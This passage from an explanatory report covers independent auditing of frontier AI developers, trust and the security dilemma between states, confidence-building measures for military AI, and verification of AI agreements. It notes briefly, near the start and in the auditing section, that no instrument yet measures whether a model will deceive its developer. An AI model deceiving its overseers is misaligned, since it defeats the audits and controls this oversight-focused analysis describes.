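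For AI companies, the experiment is good evidence that an auditor's report can be nearly worthless when the client chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so the experiment does not show which change would help most. An AI company that changed only who pays the auditor might see a much smaller effect.

The comparison also has practical limits. Anyone with the right probe can remeasure the dust in a chimney a week later, but no instrument measures whether a model will deceive its developer. A second team could repeat some tests and catch an auditor who had invented the results, but two teams using the same poor test would agree on the wrong answer. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas very few organisations can assess a frontier model. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants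 that polluted, so an honest report had consequences.

### Independence when no money changes hands

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no fee. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But both evaluators still need access, which only the companies can give them. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may fear that the company will not invite them back, much as an auditor in Gujarat might have feared losing a client.

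Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks financial ties are not the only concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

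Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on this point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But Gyges wrote before METR published its November assessment, which criticised Anthropic's public wording and disclosed the redactions. A captured evaluator would probably not have done either, though one report doesn't show how METR would act if it found something that threatened a major release.

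Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues more broadly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that AI companies have often paid the organisations that review them and lured away those organisations' staff with better pay and shares. Evaluators who hope to work for a company later have a reason to judge it leniently. Nguyen wants companies to disclose what they pay reviewers and on what terms, and doubts that the public or American allies will accept the system as independent unless reviewers have separate funding and guaranteed access.

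*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the American advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Even an independent auditor with a narrow brief can give a company a certificate to show in court. If the ministry asked an auditor only whether the border company followed its own procedures, the company could pass even if those procedures never mentioned new types of aircraft.

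### What employees may tell an auditor

Auditors depend on employees to explain documents and to mention what the documents leave out, so a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 bears on audits. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

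The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders do not have the messages or OpenAI's investigation, so they cannot tell which account is right. A company may dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if the recipient was an evaluator. But whichever account is right, an engineer who is unsure what the rules allow will tell an auditor less. A written rule on what staff may say, and protection for those who follow it, would help honest companies as well as auditors. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors, which it published five weeks later, cover discussions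 with employees.

### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It wants evaluators to see this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. It said its redactions from METR's assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could make the race between companies more dangerous.

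Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should remain secret, and suggest protecting them with methods that other industries use. Companies negotiating a merger, for instance, let a small team read confidential files in a closed room and report only its conclusions. When a company withholds evidence without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

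The company decides what is too sensitive to publish, and a sentence that reveals a trade secret can also embarrass it. Someone else therefore needs to read the full report. In Transluce's pilot, the board committee will read it. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would give it to an outside oversight body that can also inspect the audit. That body could tell the public whether the redactions were fair without revealing what they covered.

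### Who oversees the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of publicly traded companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. They prefer private auditors under public supervision to government auditors, both because governments struggle to hire enough experts and to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI. Nguyen similarly proposes that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation with the power to certify evaluators and to set and enforce rules.

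Both proposals also address who pays auditors. Nguyen wants AI companies to finance an independent grantmaker that would pay evaluators, similar to Gujarat's central fund. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require payment from a source other than the company, along with waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. Pooling the money would not be enough if each company could still choose its auditor from the pool's list, because auditors would then compete to be chosen.

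American law so far requires little. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a frontier model, but does not require developers to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed this before it passed. The original 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. This would encourage companies to seek certificates, but it is the kind of arrangement that CDT fears, because injured people would find it harder to win compensation from developers that a lenient body had certified.

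Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers to get a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers can decide whether their tools fall under the law, so the researchers could not tell whether a missing report was a breach. A law on frontier AI could fail in the same way if it let developers decide which models needed an audit.

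The British government has started with the people who carry out the checks. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) planned a group of experts and professional bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills that AI assurance requires, as a step towards professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new methods. Accepted methods have to exist before a certificate can show that an auditor knows them, and researchers are still developing methods to detect the kind of deception that AAL-3 and AAL-4 auditors would have to detect.

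## Trust between states and confidence-building measures

Even with a favourable audit of the border company, state B would not know what state A means to do with the system. For that, B needs what Marijan calls interstate trust. International relations scholars have studied for decades how a state could come to trust another state it fears.

### What it means for one state to trust another

Andrew Kydd defines trust as a "belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation", in a passage from his 2005 book that Wheeler (2008) discusses. On this definition, state B trusts state A if B thinks A would rather both sides kept their strike aircraft far from the border than attack while B's aircraft are away. A need not like B to have this preference. B can also hold the belief to a degree, for instance by thinking that A is 60 per cent likely to prefer mutual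 cooperation.

Aaron Hoffman's *Building Trust* puts more weight on what a state is willing to risk. A state trusts another if it is willing to place its interests under the other's control because it predicts that the other will at least do it no harm. B would trust A in this sense if it let A's air traffic controllers guide B's airliners along the border. Hoffman argues that governments fear domination from outside and political rivals at home. In his view, trusting relationships emerge after agreements that protect governments from both. Such agreements give each government a say in joint decisions, as well as concessions that may placate its domestic opponents.

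Nicholas Wheeler considers Kydd's account inadequate. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, he argues that a belief about self-interest cannot amount to trust, because parties who keep promises out of self-interest will break them when doing so serves their interests better. In a later book, *Trusting Enemies*, he argues that the leaders of hostile states can bond when they meet face to face, until they care about each other's security and stop calculating the risk of betrayal.

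Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-4*, praise Wheeler's book but point out how rarely this happens. Of his three cases, only Mikhail Gorbachev's meetings with Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush produced both trust and an agreement. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other when they met in Lahore, but Pakistan's military leaders sabotaged the result. In the third case, Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader never met. Similarly, the presidents of A and B might trust each other while the officers in the two border control rooms do not.

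Keating and Ruzicka, in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, suggest judging whether one state trusts another by whether it hedges against being let down. They think cooperation, friendly speeches and calculated risks are all poor signs of trust. If B signs an agreement with A but keeps its interceptors on alert, B is cooperating with A without trusting it.

Kydd's definition leaves out the bond that Wheeler values, but a state can use it to work out how much trust it needs before cooperation is worth the risk.

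### The security dilemma

A state may have reason to fear another state that has no wish to attack it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer also make other states less safe. Bars on a home's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also seize Germany's colonies and trade. The British noticed the threat from Germany's new fleet but often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

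The border system creates the same dilemma. A may want it only to avoid a surprise attack. But B sees that if A can identify and shoot down B's bombers, A has less to fear from retaliation and could more safely strike first.

Fear can also narrow the options a government considers. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the possibility that neither would.

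A state that believes its neighbour has good intentions must still consider that they may change, since leaders cannot bind their successors. With AI, capabilities can also change quickly. A new airfield takes months to build in full view of satellites, whereas a software update might give the neighbour's surveillance system a targeting function overnight.

### How much trust cooperation needs

Kydd turned the dilemma into a game. In a simple version, A and B each decide whether to keep their strike aircraft away from the border (cooperate) or move them up to it (defect), without knowing what the other will do. For A, the outcomes are worth:

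| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| A defects | 3 | 2 |

A trustworthy state values the outcomes in this way, so it would rather cooperate with a cooperative neighbour than exploit it. An untrustworthy state always defects. Let t be the probability, on A's evidence, that B is trustworthy, and suppose that a trustworthy B would cooperate. If A cooperates, it can expect 4t + 0(1 − t), which is 4t. If A defects, it can expect 3t + 2(1 − t), which is 2 + t. Cooperating is better when 4t > 2 + t, or

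t > 2/3.

The officer's rule for acting on a flag has the same form. A loses 2 if it trusts B wrongly and gains 1 if it trusts B rightly, so its threshold for trusting B is 2/(1 + 2), or 2/3.

If A installs an early-warning system, an attack no longer catches its aircraft on the ground. Being exploited is still bad, but it is now worth 1 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better when 4t + (1 − t) > 2 + t, or t > 1/2. A can therefore cooperate with B at a lower level of trust than before, even though it has learned nothing new about B.

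Jervis had made the same point with an example from the years after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because the sea gave it time to respond. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not wait for an aggressor to show its intentions, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general rule that the trust peace requires rises with what a state gains by striking first and with what it loses if the other side does. A single AI system can change both the gain and the loss. Suppose the border system gives A early warning but also protects A's bombers during an attack, which raises the value of exploiting B from 3 to 3.5. The threshold then goes back up to 2/3. If the value rose above 4, A would prefer attacking a cooperative B to living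 in peace with it, which is what B feared.

Trust also has to be mutual. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure of B, but B is only 50 per cent sure of A and has no early warning. B will move its aircraft up, and because A can predict this, it has to do the same even though it trusts B. A therefore has a selfish reason to care whether B trusts it. Even when both states' trust is above the threshold, they can end up in conflict if each expects the other to defect.

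Taking turns can help. Suppose A, without early warning, keeps its aircraft back first and B watches before deciding. A trustworthy B responds in kind, so A can expect 4t from cooperating and 2 from defecting, and the threshold is 1/2 instead of 2/3. However, B may misread what it sees. If a trustworthy B mistakes A's restraint for an attack with probability m, and then defects, A should cooperate only when 4t(1 − m) > 2, or

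t > 1/(2(1 − m)).

If B misreads A one time in ten, A has to be 56 per cent sure of B. If B misreads A one time in four, the threshold is back at 2/3, and at one time in two no amount of trust is enough. An AI system that misidentifies routine flights as bombers therefore raises the level of trust needed for peace, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study what happens when two states play such a game repeatedly. Suppose A keeps its aircraft back, but B's radar wrongly shows them approaching, and B moves its own aircraft up. If A doesn't know about the radar error, it sees an unprovoked threat and responds to it. In the model, a single error of this kind can start a conflict that never ends. But if each state always knows what the other perceived, two trustworthy states eventually learn to live in peace.

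Kydd concluded that only a small share of conflicts should arise between two states that both want peace, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in repeated games such conflicts can remain quite likely even when misreadings are very rare. The states in their model, unlike real governments, care only about the current round, but the model still gives rivals a good reason to tell each other what their sensors have shown.

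### Costly signals and cheap declarations

A state that falls short of the threshold can try to earn more trust with a costly signal, an act that a trustworthy state can afford and an untrustworthy one would rather avoid. Suppose A thinks B is 40 per cent likely to be trustworthy, and B signs a declaration on the responsible use of military AI. If every trustworthy state would sign it, and nine in ten untrustworthy states would too, the probability that B is trustworthy rises only to

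0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.43.

If B does something that only one in five untrustworthy states would do, the probability rises to

0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.77,

which is enough for A to cooperate.

In June 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised that his country would not use nuclear weapons first. He moved no missiles to back the promise, and NATO governments gave it little weight. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tanks and river-crossing units from Eastern Europe. An invading army needs river-crossing units far more than a defending one does, so an expansionist leader would have been reluctant to give them up. Kydd treats Gorbachev's concessions in those years as signals that such a leader would have been reluctant to send.

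A signal can also be too risky to send. B might be trustworthy and still refuse to withdraw all its aircraft, for fear that A is not. Scholars known as offensive realists argue that this problem has no solution, because any gesture safe enough for a frightened state to make is also safe enough for an aggressor to fake. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out and tests Kydd's answer, a game with two rounds in which the first is about something less important than the second.

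Take the border game with early warning, so that being exploited is worth 1. An untrustworthy state now values exploiting B at 4 and mutual cooperation at 3. Let s be the ratio of the first round's stakes to the second's, and suppose each side takes cooperation in the first round as proof of trustworthiness.

An untrustworthy state that bluffs by cooperating in the first round loses s, whatever the other side does. If the other side is trustworthy, the bluffer can exploit it in the second round and gain 2, so on average it gains 2t. Bluffing therefore leaves it worse off if s is greater than 2t. A trustworthy state that cooperates in the first round gains s if the other side is trustworthy and loses s if it is not, an average loss of s(1 − 2t) when t is below one half. It also expects to gain 2t from peace in the second round, so it will take the risk if s is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

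If a state thinks the other is 25 per cent likely to be trustworthy, the first step has to be between 50 and 100 per cent as important as the second. If it thinks the likelihood is only 10 per cent, the first step has to be between 20 and 25 per cent as important. Kydd's main conclusion is that a suitable first step exists at every level of trust above zero. But the range is very narrow when trust is low, and no government can measure stakes this precisely.

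The other side also has to recognise that a concession is costly. Jervis and colleagues explain that, for Wheeler, this depends on the observer's perception. This is a particular problem for concessions in software. A could delete the part of its model that tracks aircraft on B's side of the border, but B could not see this, and A could restore the part from a copy within minutes. Moving a radar out of range of the border would be more convincing, because B could watch A do it and would notice if A moved the radar back.

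### Confidence-building measures for military AI

In a brief, Marijan recommends that states adapt Cold War confidence-building measures to AI. The brief draws on a 2021 report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a 2021 article by Horowitz and Kahn, and a 2022 study by Ioana Puscas for UNIDIR. Five of the measures in this literature would place very different burdens on a state that meant to deceive.

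| Measure | What it reveals | What it costs a deceiver | Closest Cold War model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of major tests and deployments | When and where a system will operate | The advantage of surprise, if others would see an unannounced deployment | The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, under which states announced large manoeuvres 21 days ahead |
| Incident channel | What each side believes has happened | Little the first time, but others stop believing a state that they catch lying | The 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement |
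| Register of systems | Types of system, policies and safeguards | Little, unless others can discover what it left out | Exchanges of military data, and later the UN Register of Conventional Arms |
| Observers at exercises | How crews use a system | The effort of training crews to put on a show | The 1986 Stockholm agreement, which required invitations to large exercises |
| Declared human control over nuclear weapons | Official policy | Almost nothing | Brezhnev's promise of 1982 |

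Advance notice works best for activities that other states can see. Under the Helsinki Final Act, states announced manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, which are hard to hide. State A could tell state B that it will fly autonomous drones along the border next Tuesday. B would then be less likely to mistake them for an attack, and if drones arrived unannounced on Monday, B would have reason to trust A less. Notice of a software update is less useful to B, because B cannot see an update that A did not announce.

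Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, based on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Those navies had been harassing each other at sea, so they agreed on rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, such as not staging mock attacks, and met every year to discuss breaches. Similar rules could cover how far a drone must stay from a crewed aircraft, and which side has to explain itself if a drone comes closer.

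A direct line between the two control rooms would be even more useful at the border. When A's system flags an aircraft, the duty officer could ask B whether one of its airliners has lost its transponder. B has every reason to tell the truth about an airliner but also to lie about a bomber, so the officer should compare the answer with something B could not have invented in the last minute, such as a flight plan filed that morning. The line would also let B tell A what its own sensors had shown. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, sharing this information is what allows two peaceful states to recover from an error.

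Marijan's proposed register would include annual reports on incidents and near misses, and a neutral body such as the International Committee of the Red Cross could hold and assess the data. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) explains why the reports might contain little information. States see AI as central to their future power, and details of how a system works could help an enemy poison its data or interfere with it. Many states therefore take transparency to mean making sure that their own operators understand a system. States are inconsistent even in reporting arms transfers, which is an established practice. State A could truthfully register "an air-surveillance system with human oversight" without telling State B anything new.

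Observers would learn more. If B's officers attended an exercise in A's control room, they could see whether a second officer looks at the raw radar before fighters take off. To deceive them, A would have to train its crews in a false routine and rely on everyone to keep the secret. But observers cannot tell from a screen what the software can do. Checking that would require some form of technical inspection.

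A state can easily make a false declaration that humans control its nuclear weapons, since outsiders can't see whether a machine has a part in the decision. Such a declaration can still be useful between states that already believe each other, because it rules out one cause of accidents and gives their military planners a common rule. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, according to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The resolution might have limited how the United States and China run their arsenals, which made it harder for them to accept than a sentence in a joint statement.

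Puscas advises states to begin with politically easy steps, alone or in pairs, and to bring in more states later. Kydd's game supports starting small, but also suggests that some of the easiest steps, such as publishing a national AI strategy, will not build much trust because a deceiver would take them too. The same is true of a shared glossary of AI terms, which Marijan also suggests. But a glossary or a direct line can still be useful, because it reduces mistakes between states whatever they think of each other's intentions.

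### Where states stand

The REAIM summits have produced three documents, none of them binding. RSIS records how support changed:

| Summit document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023: Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024: Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026: Pathways to Action | 45 by the latest official count | No | No |

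*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign the declaration in A Coruña. RSIS mentions the possibility at the time that the United States would annex Greenland.

The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of signatories includes few pairs of rivals. Greece and Turkey both signed, but Pakistan signed without India, Ukraine without Russia, South Korea without North Korea, and Armenia without Azerbaijan. A confidence-building measure is supposed to work between states that fear each other, so the number of signatories matters less than whether they include such pairs.

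The 2026 document includes only two of the five core recommendations from GC REAIM, the summits' global commission. States left out the recommendations for a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit in 2023. It asks states to test military AI, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the version it opened for signature that November. More than 50 states endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia did not.

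Marijan describes a UN conference in March 2025 where China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called for trust-building and multilateral cooperation and criticised the United States for pressing its allies not to sell advanced chips to China. The chip restrictions are another example of the security dilemma, since the United States sees them as a precaution against China's military use of AI, while to China they look like evidence of hostile intent.

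The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 in 2024. Secretary-General António Guterres called it an important first step towards getting states to assess the risks and opportunities of military AI. The two countries followed it with resolution 80/58 in 2025, which called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. RSIS sees the resolutions as a way to bring ideas from the REAIM summits to more states, rather than as a rival to the summits.

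The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 concerns frontier AI in general rather than military AI, and both governments and companies signed it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor China is on the list. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that a list from the Canadian prime minister's office had six governments and ten companies, and that others can still sign.

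Some of the Paris Call's promises are fairly definite. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. All signatories agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive ones. The passage closest to an incident channel is much weaker. In it, signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth. By the test of a costly signal, CeSIA is right about the incident passage, since a government that intended to share nothing could easily sign it.

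Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The next day he told the Security Council that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for states to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), though he cannot compel them to do so.

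### Whether the measures need trust to begin with

Marijan calls trust "both an input and an output" of successful governance. If states need trust before they will agree to confidence-building measures, and gain it only from those measures, hostile states may never adopt any. The signatures from A Coruña fit this worry, since rivals mostly did not sign the same lists.

Yoder and Haynes found some support for Kydd's model in the laboratory. They had people play his two-round game, with the same payoffs as the border game with early warning, each reduced by 2. Cooperation in the first round helped trustworthy players recognise each other, especially when the stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But the effect was much smaller than his model implies, and trustworthy players often competed. They cooperated substantially less when trust was low at the start, although Kydd had argued that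 trustworthy states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are.

Governments might do better than people in a laboratory because they have intelligence services and years of dealings to learn from. But they might also do worse, because, as Wheeler's reviewer Janice Gross Stein notes, leaders who see someone as an enemy tend to explain away signs of peaceful intent.

The Cold War is the main evidence that hostile states can agree on confidence-building measures. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Each side could accept these measures without believing that the other was peaceful, as long as it feared an accidental war more than it valued the freedom to harass and surprise the other.

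Deborah Larson argues in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* that rivals can overcome distrust through a series of small agreements, in which each side tests the other's good faith at limited risk. She also warns that some governments encourage distrust of a foreign enemy to justify their rule at home, and such a government may not want the test to succeed.

States can cooperate extensively without trust. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, studied Europe's smallest states over several centuries and found that most hedge by accepting arrangements that let them opt out, give them a large part in joint decisions, or expire after a set time. Egypt's Anwar Sadat and Israel's Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely, as Stein recalls, yet Sadat's visit to Israel convinced most of its senior leaders that his intentions were peaceful. Two years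 of hard bargaining followed, and the resulting agreement has lasted for decades.

The Cold War also shows the limits of these measures. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, then 20 years old, did not connect the air traffic controllers who might have identified the aircraft. In 1985, although relations were still poor, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic control centres around the North Pacific.

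States A and B could start by setting up a similar line between their control rooms before any missile incident occurs. The line would be worth having even if each thought the other was probably hostile, because neither gains anything from accidentally destroying an airliner. Keeping strike aircraft away from the border would take far more trust, and B might reasonably refuse until it had its own early warning.

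## Verifying agreements on AI between states

State B might pull its strike aircraft back from the border sooner if it could check that state A had done the same. Verification means checking what a party has declared or agreed to without relying on its word. B can photograph A's airfields from a satellite, but a promise about software is much harder to check. If A promises never to connect the border system to its missile launchers, a satellite can't show whether A has kept the promise.

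### What "trust, but verify" meant in 1987

On 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. At the signing, Reagan quoted a Russian maxim, "trust, but verify", which Gorbachev said Reagan repeated at every meeting (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987).

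Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each declared their missiles and sites, and inspectors from the other side visited to check the declarations. In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 of these inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors then watched 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones being destroyed. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived outside one at Magna in Utah, where they checked vehicles leaving the plants. Each side could also visit declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the late 1990s, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

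The inspections let each government check how many missiles the other had destroyed, but American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Like early warning in Kydd's game, the inspections meant that cooperation required less trust, but still some.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that American officials later rejected the proposal because Soviet inspectors could have used it to study American stealth technology and radar. The negotiators then agreed on narrower checks, including a sensor at the Soviet plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

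Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. The monitoring has to be open enough to make cheating a bad bet. But if it reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned in a war or an arms race. Let L be the lowest probability of detection that deters cheating, and H the highest that the monitored state can safely allow. A deal is possible only if

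L ≤ H.

Suppose state B needs at least a 60 per cent chance of discovering a secret link between state A's border system and its missile launchers. If B's inspectors have to examine the software, they will also learn which flight paths the classifier misjudges, so A might refuse any inspection with more than a 30 per cent chance of finding a link. B's minimum is then higher than A's maximum, and the states cannot agree. If a sealed device could check the launchers' cables and report only whether they carry signals from the control room, A might accept an 80 per cent chance of detection, and a deal would be possible.

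In the model, states can always reach a deal if monitoring reveals only cheating, however tempting cheating is, because they can make the checks as strict as they need. Real inspections usually reveal more than cheating. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count. They did not agree to limit air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production and only intrusive inspections could have verified the limits. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

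Iraq shows how badly the problem can end. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. That office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

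Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war. Their claim is hard to test, since the United States also wanted to overthrow Saddam. But the case shows why a state with no forbidden weapons might turn inspectors away. It also weakens one possible solution, a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, because the monitored state has to believe that its enemy's spies have not joined the monitor's staff.

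Better technology can also make agreement harder. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that information that helps a state check an agreement can also give it a military advantage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this to AI data centres. They are large and easy to see, like missile silos, but one data centre may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. Records of how its chips are used might reveal how fast a state could mobilise computing power in a crisis, and a future AI system might extract more from those records than anyone can today. A cautious state would therefore release fewer of them, leaving its rival less certain and likely to ask for more.

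### How many inspections deter cheating

Suppose state A has declared 100 data centres under an agreement, two of them break the rules, and inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit. If they choose 20 data centres at random, the probability that they miss both violations is

(80/100) × (79/99) = 0.64,

so they find at least one with probability 36 per cent. If they inspect 50, the probability rises to 75 per cent.

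Now suppose that a violation gains A 1 if nobody detects it and costs A 3 if someone does. If d is the probability of detection, A can expect

(1 − d) − 3d = 1 − 4d,

which is negative when d is above 25 per cent. Fourteen inspections would be enough to deter A, because they would find a violation 26 per cent of the time. But the number depends heavily on the gain. If A thought that a secret lead in AI would be worth 9 instead of 1, detection would have to exceed 75 per cent, which takes 50 inspections.

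Both calculations leave out data centres that A has not declared. Inspectors would miss these, just as an auditor would miss a system that a company left off its list.

The calculations also assume that someone punishes every violation that inspectors find. Penalties such as sanctions hurt the states that impose them too, so those states may hesitate to act. If they punish only half of the violations they detect, and A keeps its gain from the rest, the probability of detection has to exceed 50 per cent to deter A. If they punish fewer than one in four, even certain detection will not deter it. Late discovery may not help either, since A may already have trained a forbidden model and copied it.

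No formula can settle how much risk of cheating a government should accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

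### Checking declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check compliance with rules about the development and use of large AI models. It focuses on activities that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. States would check the chips, which are easier to account for than AI's other inputs. Electricity has too many other uses, and an algorithm fits on a small disk.

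Under their framework, AI companies and cloud providers would confidentially declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Suppose a company declares that it used 10,000 chips for three months to train a model. The verifier, which could be a rival government or an international body, would then have to establish four things:

1. The company trained the model in the way it declared.
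2. The model meets the agreed rules, for example by passing a test for help with biological weapons.
3. The company did not also use those chips for large undeclared work.
4. Nobody has another large group of chips that they have not declared.

If all four hold, no large use of AI chips breaks the rules. A violator will target the check it is most likely to evade, so the weakest check largely determines the chance of detection. If three of the checks would each catch a violator 90 per cent of the time but the search for undeclared chips would succeed only 20 per cent, the violator will hide its chips and face a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

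### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each layer, if states implemented it fully, could cover all four checks.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Limited versions exist | Hardware flaws are hard to repair, and one side may distrust the manufacturer |
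| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions require redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs of what chips are doing | Needs development | Small violations can fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations safely | Could start soon | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
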